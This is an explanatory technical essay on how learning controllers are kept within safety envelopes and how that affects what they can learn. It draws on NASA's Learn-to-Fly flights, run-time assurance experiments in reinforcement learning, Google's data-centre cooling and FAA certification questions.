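A tight envelope limits the harm a learning controller can do, but it also limits the controller's performance and the variety of data from which the controller and its assessors learn. A wider envelope gives better data, but protection then acts closer to the hazard limit, so a fault in protection is more likely to cause harm.

Widening the taxiing aircraft's envelope leaves the backup less time in reserve. Suppose the aircraft reaches its limit while drifting outward at 2 m/s, the network keeps accelerating it outward at 1 m/s² until the backup takes over, and the sensors and brakes work perfectly. At the first limit of 4.47 m, the backup can take up to 0.74 seconds to act and still stop the aircraft on the runway. At the widened limit of 5.29 m, it has only 0.59 seconds. The design already allows for a delay of 0.5 seconds, so the reserve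 falls from 0.24 to 0.09 seconds.

The benefit for learning can also be calculated. Suppose engineers want to know how strongly a steering command moves the aircraft. They add a test command of size $a$ to the normal steering and measure the response $N$ times, with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$ each time. The standard error of their estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma}{a\sqrt{N}}.$$

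If the envelope permits a test command only half as large, engineers need four times as many measurements for the same accuracy. Small tests also won't show them an effect that appears only at large deviations, such as a skidding tyre, however many they run.

### Learn-to-Fly

NASA's Learn-to-Fly project tried to replace much of the wind-tunnel testing and simulation that normally comes before a first flight. The aircraft starts with a rough guess at its aerodynamics, fits a better model as it flies, and adjusts its controller to match. The computer adds small test signals to the commands for the control surfaces. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan explain in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* that these signals are sine waves, chosen so that the program can tell the effects of the surfaces apart and the aircraft strays only slightly from its path.

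A good controller cancels disturbances, including test signals. Snyder, Bacon and colleagues call this a paradox in *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, because the program needs to observe the response that the controller suppresses. The cruise control has the same problem. With feedback, the controller cancels almost all of an extra degree of throttle, so the speed rises by 0.01 mph instead of 10 mph, too little to show on a speedometer that reads in tenths.

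The project ran into trouble of this kind while developing Woodstock, a glider with joined wings. In simulation, the modelling program worked well with a simple controller, and the full controller worked well with a perfect model. When the two ran together, some control surfaces buzzed at high frequency, and the estimated effects of some surfaces were wrong by 30 to 50%. The engineers attributed these estimation errors to the weakened test signals. Making the controller less aggressive did not stop the buzzing, but changing the list of mathematical terms available to the modelling program did. They changed it partly to remove a term that extrapolated badly. Suppression was only part of the problem, although Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan also report that rejecting too much disturbance hindered the modelling in simulation.

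In flight, the results depended heavily on the aircraft. The E1, a small radio-controlled racing aircraft, flew well during learning. In its hardest test, a feedback loop made the aircraft unstable in pitch by moving one elevator, which the learning system could neither measure nor command. The human pilot could barely control the aircraft with the stick at or near its limits. Under the learning system, the aircraft went through a couple of large pitch oscillations, the system identified the instability, and the aircraft flew to its waypoint. For the first few seconds the system was still using a model of a stable aircraft, so staying in the air depended on the controller's robustness. The two papers describe several of the same flights, so they are not independent evidence.

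Woodstock lost control on both flights. It had no engine, so the team released it from a tethered balloon at an extreme angle of attack, where the aerodynamics are poorly understood. On the first flight, the controller raised the nose at once, the tail hit the balloon's support structure, and the glider spiralled to the ground. On the second, the small test range forced the glider to turn soon after release, apparently before it had learned to control itself, and it stalled. A faulty altimeter then triggered a landing mode that kept the nose too high for it to recover.

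The launch and the altimeter make Woodstock a poor test of the learning method alone, but the flights show that a learning controller needs time and space before it has to do anything difficult. Snyder and colleagues suggest adding a function that balances modelling against control and lets the aircraft learn enough before it starts to navigate. The E1 had this time and space because its pilot took off and climbed to a suitable altitude before switching the learning on.

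### The price of certification

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, measured how much a safety filter changes a controller's commands. Their controller divides the capacity of a network link among queues of waiting data. The filter makes the smallest correction that keeps each queue below a cap. If $q$ is the amount waiting, $\bar A$ the most that can arrive in the next interval and $Q$ the cap, the amount removed from the queue must be at least

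$$q + \bar A - Q.$$

With a cap of 100 packets, 60 waiting and at most 30 about to arrive, the formula gives −10, so the filter requires no removals. If the engineers can guarantee only that no more than 50 will arrive, the filter requires the controller to remove at least 10. The filter acts earlier for the same queue because the engineers know less about the traffic. Out-of-date readings have the same effect, since the filter must allow for any packets that may have arrived since the last reading.

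Bilal and colleagues call the distance between the proposed and the corrected command the "price of certification". In their simulations, the corrections were small under light load when the controller was well behaved, and grew under bursts of traffic. At times the limits were incompatible with the available capacity, so the filter used the command that came closest to meeting them. Checking a command took an average of 0.04 milliseconds with 128 queues and 0.34 milliseconds with 512, which is about a third of a one-millisecond control interval.

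However, a large correction does not necessarily worsen performance. The filter hardly affected delay or throughput with two harmless controllers, one of which chose its commands at random. With a controller designed to starve some queues, it reduced the longest delays and restored throughput. The distance therefore measures how much freedom the controller loses, and performance has to be measured separately. The tests used a Python simulator that lacked the irregularities of real network hardware, so the corrections on a real network may well be larger.

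For a controller that learns, the timing of corrections matters as much as their size. The filter overrides the controller mostly under heavy load, where it has the least data, and each override leaves it without data on what its own command would have done.

### Learning with protection switched on

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, studied how this protection affects reinforcement learning. They trained 880 controllers in simulation to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They varied the type of protection, the learning algorithm and the way the training data recorded interventions, and repeated each combination with ten random starting points. They then tested every controller with protection on and off, because a controller that does much worse without protection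 has come to depend on it.

This happened in some cases but not others. The table gives docking success rates for one learning algorithm and a Simplex design that simulates the backup's path in every cycle. "Penalty" means the controller lost a little reward whenever protection intervened during training.

| Task | Training | Success with protection on | Success with protection off |
|---|---|---|---|
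| Docking in 2D | No penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Penalty | 89% | 92% |

The penalty reduced dependence but did not always remove it. Results also varied widely between controllers that differed only in their random starting point, so a developer who trains one controller cannot assume it will match the average.

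A controller can also depend on protection without this showing in its success rate. With a Simplex design that uses a boundary calculated in advance, controllers trained without a penalty succeeded at two-dimensional docking 85% of the time with protection on and 83% with it off. But with protection off, they broke the speed limits in about 155 of 230 time steps. Controllers trained with the penalty docked 89% of the time with protection off, and broke the limits in about one time step in 565.

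Hamilton and colleagues found that Simplex with a boundary calculated in advance worked best for training. They suggest this is because it intervenes at the last moment, so the controller can explore freely and produce more varied data. Filters that steer the controller away from the boundary restrict it more and may produce many near-duplicate examples. If this explanation is right, the protection that is best for learning also leaves the least time to recover from a mistake. Replacing the controller's commands in the training data with those issued by the protection gave the worst results. With one of the two algorithms, controllers trained this way never docked in two dimensions, even with protection on.

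The most consistent approach was to train without protection and penalise violations. That is possible in a simulator but not on a real aircraft, where Hamilton and colleagues recommend protection with a penalty for each intervention. Their evidence is limited to simulations with perfect knowledge of the state, and one of the two algorithms almost never learned to dock in two dimensions, with or without protection, possibly because the reward had been designed for the other algorithm. They left transfer to real hardware for later work.

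A controller that depends on protection is not necessarily dangerous as long as the protection works, but the protection has to be more reliable. If the controller reaches the edge of the envelope 100 times as often, protection must fail one-hundredth as often each time it is needed to keep the accident rate the same. Developers should therefore test controllers in simulation with protection off, and count interventions as failures of the controller even when nothing goes wrong.

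### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has used a learning controller within deliberately narrow limits to cool its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible actions will affect energy use, and the system picks the action that should save the most energy within its safety constraints. A local control system checks each instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the controller breaks a constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, and operators can return to conventional rules at any time.

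Google restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this sacrificed some energy savings for safety and reliability. The improvement in cooling efficiency still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. The controller evidently had room to improve within tight limits. How much it improved is less certain, because the published graph shows a trailing twelve-month average. If the first values included months before the launch, part of the rise came from those months dropping out of the average.

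The savings Google gave up are hard to quantify. An earlier system, which only made recommendations, saved around 40% of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The ten-point difference cannot simply be attributed to the narrower limits, because the two figures may come from different sites, periods and measures, and the people who vetted the recommendations may have contributed to the earlier savings. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) also cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may indicate little about what other operators can achieve.

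*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller savings, about 9% and 13%, from live trials at two other sites, run with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the sites were a university campus and a mixed-use building with shops, flats and a clinic. The trials compared the learning controller directly with Trane's own, and both kept to the comfort limits about equally well. This measures the savings better than a comparison with past performance would, but the trials covered only two sites.

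The Google and Trane controllers also treated uncertainty differently. Google's data-centre controller discarded low-confidence actions, which was cautious, but it could have learned the most from them. SafeOpt, by contrast, tries the most uncertain of the settings it classifies as safe. The controller in the Trane trials explored occasionally, choosing among actions that had already passed its checks.

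Gamble and Gao wrote that Google would expand the limits as the technology matured. There seems to be no public account of whether it did. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a system that makes recommendations for people to review and carry out, which would mean less autonomy than in 2018. The article may be describing the earlier system, though, and a trade magazine is weak evidence either way. The case therefore supports starting with tight limits but provides no evidence about widening them. Cooling is also relatively forgiving, because the controller acts only every five minutes and the operators can fall back on conventional control, neither of which is true for an aircraft at the edge of a runway.

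### Ways to make room for learning

Engineers can let a controller learn outside its service envelope without exposing users to the risk, but each way of doing so leaves something unproved:

| Method | Main cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in simulation | Building and checking an accurate simulator | That the real machine behaves like the simulated one |
| A separate test fleet | Extra vehicles, some of which may crash | That the vehicles and conditions in service match those in the tests |
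| Temporary wider limits under supervision | Trained supervisors and a fallback they can switch to | That the system is safe in those limits without them |
| Learning offline with staged release | Delay, and a new assessment for each version | How the system behaves outside its current limits |

Simulation is the only one of these that lets a controller crash thousands of times with little harm. It suits the early stages of learning, when the controller makes its largest mistakes. But a controller can learn to exploit errors in the simulator, and more training in the same simulator will not correct this.

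A test fleet can collect useful data much faster than a fleet in service. In the earlier example of a service record, only 300 of 30,000 hours were near the edge. A test aircraft that spent half its time there would collect as many in 600 hours. The team can also choose a site with more room. If the runway edge is 30 m from the centreline instead of 10 m, the aircraft can practise deviations of 8 m with a large margin left. Flight testers similarly gain room by flying higher. But a few test aircraft in good repair provide little evidence about hundreds of worn ones, and a wide runway may have a different surface from a narrow one.

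Temporarily widening the limits allows testing on the real machine in its real surroundings, so less can differ between test and service. Supervision has worked in practice. On one E1 flight, a controller used settings calculated at half the target speed. As the aircraft accelerated, they became far too strong and it began to oscillate in roll, so the pilot took over. But supervision depends on a good fallback. The pilot could barely fly the E1 with the artificial instability, and those tests were reasonably safe because a switch could restore the normal, stable aircraft, which would be impossible on an aircraft that was unstable by design.

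Offline learning is the easiest to assure because the controller in service stays frozen. It can begin before the controller has any authority. At Google, for example, operators first decided whether to carry out each recommendation. They found that this took too much effort, which was one reason for automating the system. Staged release then limits how many people are exposed to a bad version, but the service data still come from inside the current envelope.

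The methods work best together because they leave different gaps. For the taxiing aircraft, engineers could train the network in simulation, measure braking and steering with a test aircraft on a wide runway, and check a few of those measurements on ordinary runways with a supervisor on board. They could then release a frozen version and retrain it on the ground. The aircraft would still need a margin in service, but the engineers would have less to learn from passenger flights.

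### Products that start below standard

A harder case is a product that doesn't meet the standard when it leaves the factory but should do so after learning in service. Industry raised this case with the FAA in a short set of slides, *The Benefit of AI/ML*, and distinguished it from a product that meets the standard from the start and then improves. Industry asked whether certification could accommodate a product that starts below the standard if enough operational trials showed that it would soon exceed it, and in how many representative environments the product would have to show the improvement. The slides contain no answer from the FAA.

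The case for approval is that a poor start may be worth accepting for a better product later. Suppose the standard allows one failure in 100,000 flights. A conventional product meets it exactly and never improves. A learning product fails three times as often for its first 1,000 flights and half as often afterwards. After 5,000 flights, both have the same expected number of failures, and from then on the learning product's expected total is lower. Refusing to approve it would cause more failures in the long run. The argument is stronger if the only alternative is no such system.

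The first objection is that people on the first 1,000 flights bear an extra risk for the benefit of later passengers, probably without having agreed to it. If each aircraft learns separately, every new aircraft also repeats the poor start. The improvement may never come. Learn-to-Fly worked on the E1 but failed twice on Woodstock, so successful trials on one aircraft aren't enough to show that another will learn in time.

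The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can verify the improvement. In the example, a product that never improved would still have a 97% chance of completing its next 1,000 flights without a failure, while one that had improved as promised would have a 99.5% chance. A clean record could hardly distinguish them, and by the zero-failure formula it would take 600,000 clean flights to confirm the better rate. Improvements in accuracy are easier to verify. If there is an independent reference, each flight provides thousands of measurements of a navigation system's position error, so engineers can see within days whether it is getting better.

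Regulators should therefore treat shortfalls in performance and in safety differently. A controller that steers less precisely or saves less energy than the standard requires could enter service in a limited role, if verified protection meets the safety standard without relying on the controller. The maker could claim the full performance once measurements showed it. A product that needs to learn before it is safe should do that learning in simulation or on a test fleet.

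Another question in the slides is whether a monitor that alerts the operator to substandard performance would be an adequate safeguard. If a product starts below standard, the monitor would give alerts from the first flight, and the operator would soon learn to ignore them. An alert also helps only if the operator has something safe to switch to. The slides also include a question about products that learn "in the cloud" and send updated databases to the aircraft. This arrangement is easier to approve than learning on board, because the maker can test each database before any aircraft loads it.
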